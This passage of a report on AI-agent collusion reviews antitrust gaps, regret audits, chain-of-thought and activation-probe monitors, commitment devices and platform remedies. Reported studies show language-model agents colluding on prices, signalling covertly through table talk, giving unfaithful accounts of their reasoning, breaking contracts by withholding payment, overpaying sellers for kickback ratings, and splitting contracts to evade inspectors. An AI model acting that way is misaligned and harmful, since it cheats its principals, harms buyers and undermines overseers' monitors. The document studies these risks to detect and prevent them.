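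Criminal law has a similar gap. The UK's Bribery Act covers advantages offered to or accepted by a person, and New York's commercial bribery law covers benefits given to an employee, agent or fiduciary. A high rating could count as an advantage, but a prosecutor would struggle if the only recipient were a program. The case would be much easier if the seller's staff designed the offer and somebody at the company running the buyer's agent profited from it.

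Fraud law applies more readily to machines, at least when they are the ones deceived. Under the UK's Fraud Act, a person can commit fraud by making a false statement to a system that responds without human involvement. A contractor that tells a firm's supervising agent that an easy job was difficult could therefore commit fraud even if no human reads the claim. But the prosecution still has to prove that a person was dishonest, so there may be no fraud if the contractor's agent made up the claim and nobody at the contractor knew.

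The principal may then have to rely on its contracts. It could claim against the agent's supplier if the service didn't work as promised, or against the seller if it broke a term banning rewards to the buyer's agent. Neither claim requires proof of what a program intended, but the principal must have agreed suitable terms beforehand and must discover that it paid 10 too much.

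## Detecting collusion between agents

Antitrust law can act only on collusion that someone has detected. Some investigators can see only prices, while others can read what the agents wrote, take measurements inside the models, or inspect the contracts and deposits that bind the agents.

### Screening prices

A price screen is a statistical test that flags markets for closer investigation. It might look for prices that stay well above the competitive level, or for rivals whose prices barely differ. A screen for similar prices would have flagged Danish concrete in 1994, although the competition authority's price bulletin could have made the prices converge without any agreement between the firms.

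To identify high prices, an investigator needs to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that it is 1.47 in Calvano's two-seller market because they know the costs and the demand formula. In a real market, the investigator has to estimate both.

### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing whether a seller responded as profitably as it could to the market it faced, without starting from a competitive price. They prefer records of real trading to inspections of the program, because a neural network's code reveals little about how it will set prices, and a program might behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

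Their measure is regret, the profit that a seller missed by not charging other prices. The auditor takes the seller's record and applies a replacement rule, such as "charge low wherever you charged high", while leaving the rivals' prices as they were. Calibrated regret is the average gain per round from the best such rule:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, σ is the replacement rule, and uₜ(p) is what the seller would have earned in round t by charging p.

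Suppose both sellers price high in every round. Seller A would have earned 14 instead of 10 by replacing high with low, so its regret is 4. If both always price low, replacing low with high would have cut A's profit from 6 to 2. The best rule is then to change nothing, so A's regret is 0. The calculation leaves out the rival's later retaliation, so a seller that prices high only because it fears a price war fails the audit, even if undercutting would have been a mistake.

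An easier test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but it can miss collusion. In one of the paper's examples, a seller with a unit cost of 0.1 can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per potential customer, slightly more than the 0.177 the best single price would have earned, so it passes the easier test. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised its profit to about 0.191, so its calibrated regret is positive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the easier test can miss high prices even when no seller has private information.

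The auditor also has to estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. In the 2024 version, the seller draws each price at random, records the odds, and gives every price at least a small chance. If it tries the low price in 10% of rounds, the auditor counts each sale at that price ten times. This can take a lot of data. If there are two possible prices, the seller tries each at least 10% of the time, and the authority tolerates regret of a tenth of the higher price, the paper's formula gives about 490,000 rounds for 95% confidence. That is 11 months for a program that reprices every minute and 56 years for one that reprices every hour. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so a practical test might need far fewer rounds.

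These trials could disrupt a cartel, because members might mistake a required low price for cheating. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers use cryptography to prove that each price came from the declared random draw. But if cartel members could see these proofs, they could tell a trial from cheating.

The 2025 version lets a seller leave out some prices, such as 3.00 for a shop that prefers 2.99. If the seller has tried too few prices, the auditor assumes the largest missed profit that the data allow. The seller can still pass the audit if the prices it did try rule out a large missed profit.

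### What a pass proves

A seller that fails the audit has passed up profit but has not necessarily colluded. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, the audit catches both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that learn strategies such as copying a rival's last price. An investigator who can replicate the market could tell the two apart by forcing price cuts, as Tran and Yu do.

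Passing the test shows only that a seller's prices would suit a competitor with some plausible cost and information. In Calvano's market, a seller that charges the monopoly price of 1.92 has regret of about 0.07 a round at its true unit cost of 1. But if its cost were 1.53, charging 1.92 would be its best response to a rival doing the same, and its regret would be 0. An authority that accepts any cost up to 1.60 would therefore pass a perfect cartel. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with Q-learning sellers, which failed when the authority knew their costs fairly precisely and passed when it allowed costs far above the true ones.

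Whether a commitment device helps a cartel pass the audit depends on how the device works. The fine of 5 for undercutting makes no difference, because the auditor calculates profit from prices, sales and production costs. Undercutting would still have earned 14, so regret is 4. But if each seller's software matches any price cut before customers buy, a trial of the low price earns 6. The high price is then the best one available according to the records, and both sellers pass.

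Even so, the audit has an advantage over a ban on all implicit exchange of information between programs, because the ban would also prohibit programs that compete. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proves that a broad class of learning programs cannot, in general, learn to respond well to one another without generating information that is valuable to them.

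### Bidders that look honest one at a time

Some collusion can't be detected from any one firm's prices. Suppose two bidders each bid an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages about 67. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 50, and the auctioneer loses about 17 on average. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that no test of a single bidder's history can detect this kind of coordination, however much data it uses. The bidders don't need to exchange messages during the auctions, because they can compute the same random number from a shared key and public data.

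A regret audit does little better. The coordinated bidders miss some profit, but in the paper's simulations they miss no more than honest bidders whose bids contain as much unexplained variation.

Coordination is hard to detect by comparing bidders with each other, because honest bidders' bids can also be correlated. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. They removed the part of each bid that public information explained and correlated what was left. To keep false alarms to 5% of the pairs not known to share an operator, a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. More data did not lower the threshold, because the correlations reflected real similarity between the bidders.

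Five pairs of bidders matched almost perfectly and hardly ever outbid each other, as conspirators would, but each pair belonged to a single operator, which is lawful. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspiracies. In one day's auctions, grouping 40 bidders into 23 operators more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration.

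Agents built on the same language model might coordinate in this way by accident. In a test of 20 models, the unexplained parts of bids had a correlation of 0.05 between two copies of the same model with different instructions, and almost none between different models. This small effect disappeared when the models' answers were more random.

### Reading what agents write

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before choosing a price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether this reasoning reveals collusion. Nine models set prices in pairs for 300 rounds in Calvano's market, and eight also did so in groups of three. Lee and Park compared the factors each agent mentioned, such as its rival's price, with those that statistically predicted its behaviour. The table shows five of the models, with profit on the usual scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

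| Model | Profit, two sellers | Profit, three sellers | Match between stated and actual influences, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

The models with the highest and lowest profits were almost equally poor at describing what influenced them, so inaccurate descriptions are a poor indicator of collusion. GPT-5 described its influences most accurately and still kept prices above the competitive level.

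Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning cannot be a safeguard by itself. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that accurate reasoning does not indicate competitive prices. They did not test whether a reader could identify the colluders, and a reader might well have identified Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly. Their measure of cooperative pricing is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is above the rival's last price, so two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral.

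In other settings, agents' reasoning may show little sign of collusion. Rose and colleagues ran the task from Shi and colleagues in which agents approve each other's work without seeing the complete log. At least one agent broke the rule in 229 of 480 rounds, but a language model acting as judge found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of them. The agents may not have intended to collude, since Cahyono's results suggest that such agents come to believe a summary is good enough.

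### Looking inside the models

Rose and colleagues also tried to detect collusion from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the activations of agents instructed to collude from those of honest agents. The probe gives each agent a score, and the detector combines the group's scores. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0 give 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9.

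The training data came from committees of four agents, two of which had secretly agreed how to vote. Rose and colleagues then tested the detector on tasks it had not seen, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk. A Claude model that was given the table talk and examples of collusion from the committees caught only 11 of the 20 games in which agents colluded.

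Each score in the next table is the chance that the detector ranks a random collusive run above a random honest one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Models tested | Best method's score |
|---|---|---|
| Committees on new subjects | 4 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack with secret signals | 4 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Other new tasks | 4 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Other new tasks, eight agents instead of four | 1 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
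| Lenient checking that nobody had asked for | 1 | 0.73 |

These figures overstate how well the detector would do in practice, because an investigator would not know in advance which of the five methods would work best. On blackjack with one of the models, one method scored 0.99 and another 0.40. On the lenient checking, three of the five did no better than guessing. The probe was trained on agents that knew they were colluding, so it may not detect agents that have learned the same behaviour without knowing that it is collusion.

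The detector also needs access to the activations of every agent in the group. A firm that runs all its agents on open-weight models has this access, so it could look for side deals. Competing sellers may use closed models from different AI companies, which would have to pool their measurements to look for a cartel.

### Inspecting the commitments

An investigator can also examine the commitment device itself. A contract's conditions show what the parties wanted to prevent, and a penalty for lowering a price is more suspicious than one for late delivery. The wording alone can't show whether the parties are colluding, but an investigator who knows that they compete, and roughly what they earn at each price, can work out what they would do without the contract. In the example of the two sellers, removing the fine of 5 changes each seller's best choice from the high price to the low one, and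 the buyers gain 12.

Payments between competitors are another clue, especially if a seller pays a rival shortly after cutting its own price and receives no goods in return. However, a bond that works is never forfeited, so a successful cartel may leave only its deposits as evidence. A deposit far larger than any order it supposedly protects may be securing something else, such as an agreement to collude.

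In a registry, an inspector could check what happens to sellers after they cut prices. If their ratings fall while their deliveries stay just as reliable, or if several partners act against them at once, other sellers may be punishing them. A boycott of a fraudulent seller should instead follow complaints about its goods. The inspector would also have to find out who owns the accounts, since one operator with several accounts can look like a group acting together.

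Colluders can defeat such checks by splitting the terms across contracts. Suppose the sellers replace the fine of 5 with two separate contracts, each with a fine of 2.5. An inspector who examines either contract alone finds that undercutting still pays, because 14 − 2.5 = 11.5 is more than 10. Together, the contracts reduce the profit from undercutting to 9, so the sellers keep to the cartel. The second contract could be on another ledger or under another name.

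The parties can also keep the conditions private, as in Matsushima's scheme, or share profits under a contract that never mentions prices. Nobody seems to have tested how often inspectors using these clues would recognise a collusive commitment among honest ones.

### Public prices and private bargains

Outsiders can collect the prices that sellers post, even if they can't see the sellers' costs or messages. Agents that bargain privately may leave much less of a record. An article summarised by PYMNTS gives the example of agents bargaining over the last seat on a flight. They could reach a cartel-like result through exchanges that nobody records and that people might not be able to read.

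Most of the price tests fail for bargaining, even if the final price is known. A regret audit requires many comparable rounds, but every bargain may involve a different item, buyer and deadline. The final price also doesn't show which offers an agent turned down, or whether it could have found a better one elsewhere. If the purchasing agent pays 70 for something it could have bought for 60, the records may not show the lower price.

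The principal can detect collusion more easily than an outsider because it can keep its own agent's messages and ask another agent to get a quote for the same goods. One overpayment would still look like bad bargaining, but a pattern of overpaying sellers that later give the agent high ratings would be more suspicious. A duty to keep records would help, provided it covered every channel the agents used.

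Private deals that rely on a commitment device can be easier to trace than those that rely on trust. The bargaining may leave no record, but a bond has to be held somewhere, and a rating has to be visible to the people it is meant to influence.

### False alarms among harmless deals

On the unfamiliar tasks, Rose and colleagues' best method caught 38% of collusive runs with one of the models when set to falsely flag 1% of honest runs. The table shows how the results would vary with the rate of collusion if an authority applied a detector this good to 100,000 deals between agents.

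| Collusive deals | Collusive deals caught | Honest deals flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3,800 | 900 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 380 | 990 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 | 999 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

If one deal in 1,000 is collusive and 1% of honest deals trigger an alarm, about 26 of every 27 alarms are false. Catching every collusive deal would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9%, because there are so many more honest deals. This false-alarm rate may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to read a contract, but it would be much harder to defend if each alarm froze the parties' deposits.

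A second test with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. About 14 of the 38 collusive deals and 10 of the 999 honest ones would fail both, so 59% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two tests could easily make the same mistake. For instance, two honest bidders that share an operator would look suspicious in both their bids and the payments between their accounts.

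The authority could also examine fewer deals. If it looked only at agreements between competitors, and collusion were ten times as common there, the share of alarms from a single test that were correct would rise from 3.7% to 28%. But it would have to know who was behind each agent, and it would miss side deals between a buyer's agent and a seller's.

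## Designing commitment tools that resist collusion

Since detectors miss collusive deals and flag harmless ones, it would be better to prevent colluders from using commitment devices at all. But honest traders need the same devices. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models traded under plain-language contracts they could break. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. Models acting as suppliers cheated a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. Traders who expect to be cheated will demand payment in advance or refuse to deal, unless something like escrow protects them.

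A designer therefore has to keep promises credible for useful trade while denying that credibility to deals that harm principals or outsiders.

### Why no filter can be perfect

A platform that checks every contract before agreeing to enforce it can't tell the two-seller cartel from the honest joint project by the terms or by what each party will earn, because these are the same in both. Unless the platform also knows what outsiders lose, any rule it applies must treat the two contracts alike.

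The platform could still play the odds. Enforcing the honest project creates 8 a round, while enforcing the cartel destroys 4, because the sellers gain 8 and the buyers lose 12. If a share c of such contracts are cartels, enforcing all of them changes the total by

8(1 − c) − 4c = 8 − 12c.

The total is positive as long as fewer than two-thirds of the contracts are cartels. A platform that decided only by the total would then enforce every contract, including those that cost buyers 12 a round.

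Information from outside the contract makes collusion easier to detect. For example, a contract is much more likely to create a cartel if the parties sell the same product to the same customers. That fact is useful only because it is evidence of what outsiders stand to lose. Asking the outsiders directly would also help, although a reported loss doesn't prove collusion, since a fraudulent merchant facing a boycott would report one too.

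### Restricting the terms

A platform could refuse to enforce any payment that depends on the price a party charges someone else. That would block the fine of 5 for pricing low. It would also block some useful contracts, such as a sales agent's percentage commission or an inventor's royalty.

Sellers could get round the restriction by using sales volume in place of price. Undercutting wins customers, so a fine for selling more than an agreed amount would deter it just as well. The sellers could also exchange slightly more than a third of their profits, which would sustain the high price without any agreement that refers to price. To stop that, the platform would have to ban profit-sharing between firms, which would also rule out many honest joint ventures.

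Another option is to cap each bond at the value of the order it secures. When cheating is always detected, a bond of just over 4 deters undercutting, and two sellers that also trade with each other could easily hide a bond that small in an ordinary deposit. The cap would be more effective against cartels that detect cheating slowly, because they need larger bonds.

Cong and He think that restricting the form of smart contracts could benefit consumers. They leave the choice of restrictions to future research, which they say should also consider the effect on collusion.

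### Approval by the principal

A principal that sees every commitment can refuse any that would harm it, but few people would read thousands of contracts. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that approving every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

Human approval can also conflict with the credibility of an agent's commitments. Hammond and colleagues observe that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Requiring the principal's approval before the agent signs a contract delays the deal but keeps the promise firm, whereas if the principal can cancel afterwards, the other side has to wait for that right to expire before relying on the deal. Some principals already have a crude version of this right. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a user can escape a commitment built into an agent by shutting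 the agent down.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the principal set the agent's limits once, in a contract that software enforces. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which is its only connection to the outside world. Before the agent can pay, book or send anything, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof.

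In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. The contract caps spending at €2,000 and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model that both sides chose in advance. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It requests another, but the first rating stands, so it books a different hotel, rated 8.

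The Airlock blocked the commission without detecting it, but only because the hotel was bad. A hotel that paid a commission and scored 8 would have passed, even if an equally good hotel cost less. Similarly, a price limit of 70 would not stop a purchasing agent from paying 70 for something it could get for 60. Requiring the agent to accept the lowest of three quotes would help, provided the agent could not choose which sellers to ask.

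The same software could hold a seller to a clause against charging less than the high price. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest additional approval or disclosure for contracts that may harm others, but leave open which agreements to permit.

### Contracts that outsiders can cancel

A platform could let anyone harmed by a contract apply to cancel it. Their complaints would give the platform information that a filter lacks, because they bear the loss.

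Suppose each seller posts a bond of B every round, and the buyers cancel the contract in a share v of rounds. If cancellation only returns the bonds, an undercutting seller loses (1 − v)B on average. At v = 20%, the sellers can restore the deterrent by raising the bond from just over 4 to just over 5.

Cancellation has much more effect if the buyers receive the bonds. A seller that keeps to the deal then loses an average of vB per round. At v = 20%, it loses about 1 of the 4 it gains from the cartel. At v = 50%, the bond has to exceed 8 to deter undercutting, so the expected loss exceeds 4 and the cartel is no longer profitable.

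The right to cancel also makes honest contracts less secure. If two delivery firms pool their vans, a rival that loses customers could hold up their contract with a complaint. The platform could require complainants to post a deposit, but this would also deter buyers who had each lost only a little. Somebody would still have to judge whether the law or the platform's rules should prevent that kind of loss.

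The easiest way to stop outsiders from challenging a contract is to keep it secret. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined. Those third parties rarely got notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

### Paying the first agent to report

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that gives colluders a reason to betray each other. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins the system. The first to report a collusive plan, before the plan does damage, receives the deposits of the others involved. The reporter must also put down a reporting deposit of the same size, which it loses if the system's manager finds the report false. Cryptography hides the reporter's identity.

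In the simulation, ten agents picked tasks worth 100 each. Groups of two to five could collude by reserving tasks for each other or by physically blocking other agents. The table gives the collusion rates Liu and colleagues report at particular deposits.

| Honesty deposit | Model | Full scheme | One part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 100% | n/a |
| 500 | ChatGPT-5.4 | 53% | 67% without the reward |
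| 1,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | n/a |
| 1,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 85% without anonymity |
| 2,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | n/a |
| 4,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | n/a | 53% without the reward |

Larger deposits reduced collusion, but the amount needed varied with the model and with how random its answers were. At the highest randomness tested, reducing collusion to near zero in all three models required a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000.

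The last row shows that DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at very large deposits (above 3,000), but only when the experimenters removed the reward for reporting. Liu and colleagues conclude that punishment without a reward cannot reliably deter collusion. That is a lot to infer from one model, and it is unclear why a larger penalty would make collusion more attractive.

They recommend a deposit of at least 2,000. An honest agent earned about 7,000 over the whole simulation, so the deposit would tie up more than a quarter of its earnings and could exclude newcomers with little money.

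For the two sellers, the reward can be a stronger incentive to report than leniency from a competition authority. At δ = 0.9, the cartel is worth 40 to each seller, so reporting it pays if the other seller's deposit exceeds 40, even if nobody else would ever discover the cartel. The sellers can respond by posting their own bonds, which they lose if the cartel is exposed. A bond of 20 would raise the necessary deposit from 40 to 60.

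Liu and colleagues rely on anonymity to defeat such bonds, since colluders who can't identify the reporter can't punish it. But if there are only two colluders, the one that didn't report knows that the other did. Larger groups could make every member forfeit its bond if the collusion is exposed, which doesn't require identifying the reporter.

The reward could also attract false reports. An agent that falsely accuses one other agent stands to gain one deposit and lose one, so lying is profitable if the manager believes it more than half the time. If it accuses four agents, it stands to gain four deposits and still lose only one, so the manager need only believe it more than one time in five. The manager checks a report by watching whether the accused agents go on to do what the accuser predicted, so the scheme still depends on detection, although the manager now knows where to look.

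### A written rule and an enforced one

Telling agents not to collude is much easier than collecting deposits. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works in the two-firm, two-product market that Lin and colleagues had used to study market division. The experiment used three models in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions.

One condition had no rule. In another, the prompt contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. In the third, software monitored the firms' public output and market shares for signs of coordination. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended the firm from the market. Firms could earn back good standing. The score in the table runs from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

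| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average score | Firms' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 3.10 | 79,829 |
| Rule in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 | 76,711 |
| Enforced rule | 5.6% | 1.82 | 66,815 |

The written rule worked inconsistently. With it, the average score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings.

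Enforcement seems to have worked partly by correcting firms after they started to divide the market. The software imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Firms under enforcement also received a new notice of their status every round, whereas the written rule never changed, so the reminders may explain some of the difference.

A more serious weakness is that the software penalised much the same signs of market division that the experimenters used to measure collusion. A firm could improve its score by making some of each product, whether or not buyers paid less. The fall in profit is only partial evidence that buyers gained, because the fines may account for part of it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

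This kind of enforcement could also penalise a firm that specialises because it makes one product more cheaply. And it needs an operator with the power to fine and suspend sellers. A marketplace may have that power, but nobody has it over agents that trade directly.

### Keeping sellers away from the records

Sellers that help maintain a ledger can use what they learn to detect undercutting, so Cong and He suggest letting sellers use the ledger without helping to maintain it. In the two-seller example where buyers come in 80% of rounds, this would raise the discount factor that collusion requires from 0.56 back to 0.63. It would not make collusion harder for sellers that can see each other's posted prices.

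The separation has to be strict. Suppose the system picks record-keepers at random and consults a particular seller about only 1% of deliveries. If a round has 300 deliveries, the chance that it consults that seller at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Excluding sellers completely removes experienced ones, who are often the best judges of whether a record is correct. A record-keeper could also sell what it learns. Cong and He suggest giving regulators their own access to the ledger, so they can look for collusion in records that nobody can alter later.

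A registry could also restrict access, for example by showing a seller's record only to customers who are about to order from that seller. This would make it harder for rivals to learn who had cut prices, but also harder for a new seller to study the market. A cartel member could still see the record by posing as a customer.

Idowu and colleagues describe a precedent from container shipping, where companies had been publicly announcing future price increases. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding announcements, without fining them. Idowu and colleagues also propose giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form stable partnerships. But this would erase the records of past cheating that protect honest traders.

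Changing an agent's partners, or clearing both agents' memories as Cahyono did, can end some collusion that relies on trust or habit, but neither stops a smart contract from paying out.

### Remedies that still need testing

Idowu and colleagues pair measures used against human cartels with possible equivalents for AI agents. Several of these equivalents seem untested on language-model agents.

One candidate, which they take from a 2023 proposal by Banerjee, protects the first seller to cut its price. If its rivals retaliate with cuts of their own, the platform tops up its revenue. In the two-seller example at δ = 0.8, a seller facing grim trigger earns 50 by keeping the high price. If the platform guarantees it g in every later round, undercutting earns

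14 + 0.8g / (1 − 0.8) = 14 + 4g,

which exceeds 50 when g is above 9. Each seller then wants to undercut first, so both price low from the start and the platform pays nothing.

The guarantee would fail against a contract with an automatic fine, because the rival wouldn't need to cut its price to punish the undercutter. The platform could refund the fine as well, but then the sellers could stage breaches and share the refunds. Idowu and colleagues warn of similar abuse in leniency schemes, where agents might take turns colluding and reporting.

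Other possible remedies include agents that earn rewards only for finding collusion, and audits at random times so colluders can't prepare. A platform could also keep bringing in new participants. When Free Mobile entered the French mobile market in 2012, three established operators that had avoided low-cost plans responded by launching cheap brands. A platform can easily add agents but can't give them factories or networks, so this remedy would still depend on real firms wanting to enter.

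Some of these measures would work against each other. Limiting what agents can say to one another makes a price agreement harder to negotiate, but it may also make collusion harder to report.

### Protecting principals and protecting the public

The table applies the main options to the two sellers and to the purchasing agent that overpays in return for a high rating.

| Option | Sellers' price agreement | Purchasing agent's kickback |
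|---|---|---|
| No payments tied to prices | Blocks the fine of 5, but not a profit swap | No effect, because the reward is a rating |
| Principals approve commitments | No effect, because both principals approve | Blocks it if the principal sees the favour |
| Harmed party can cancel | Works if buyers learn of the contract | The principal can recover its 10 if it finds out |
| Reward for the first report | Works if the deposits are large enough | The cheated principal may lose the deposit |
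| Sellers can't see records | Hides some price cuts | Little effect, unless it also hides the rating |
| New partners or cleared memory | No effect on a binding contract | Weakens a deal that relies on trust |

The reward for reporting works badly against the kickback because an agent's deposit usually comes from its principal. If the seller's side reports the purchasing agent, the principal, which already overpaid by 10, could also lose the deposit. The platform would need to exempt principals that didn't know about the deal, but guilty principals would then claim ignorance.

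Tools that protect principals can also make a cartel stronger. If a seller scores its agent on sales volume, or a buyer offers the agent a favour for a discount, the agent may sell at the low price against its principal's wishes. This disloyalty helps the public, because buyers get 15 instead of 8 if only one seller prices low. An Airlock that blocked every sale below the high price would prevent this disloyalty, so each cartel member could trust both its own agent and the others'.

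### If a rival platform has no limits

Firms want agents that don't cheat them, so platforms can charge for tools that protect principals. Protection for outsiders is harder to sell, because the parties to a harmful contract would rather do without it. If one platform refuses the sellers' price agreement, they can sign it on another. Each seller gains 4 a round from the cartel and would pay up to that much for a platform that doesn't vet contracts.

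Honest sellers might also leave a strict platform. If tying up money costs 1% a round, a deposit of 50 costs a seller 0.50 a round, or about 8% of its competitive profit of 6. Some would stay if customers preferred sellers on strict platforms, but customers would have to care enough to check which platforms were strict.

Cong and He expect competition between blockchains to restrain collusion, because buyers can choose the blockchain that offers them the best deal. That works when the sellers trade and make their agreement on the same blockchain, but they could trade on one that buyers use and post their bonds on another that buyers never see. Cong and He also warn that one blockchain may come to dominate, since users benefit from being where everyone else is, and regulators would then have to step in.

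A platform can't solve this problem alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure, as having no central governing authority. It also identifies coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

Rules that apply to sellers are harder to escape than rules that apply to a platform. A large buyer, such as a government department, could accept bids only from firms that certify they set their prices independently. Idowu and colleagues note that such certificates don't prevent secret talks but do make prosecution easier, because a bidder that colluded has also made a false statement. If the certificate covered agreements between bidders' agents, a bond posted on any platform to keep prices up would make it false.
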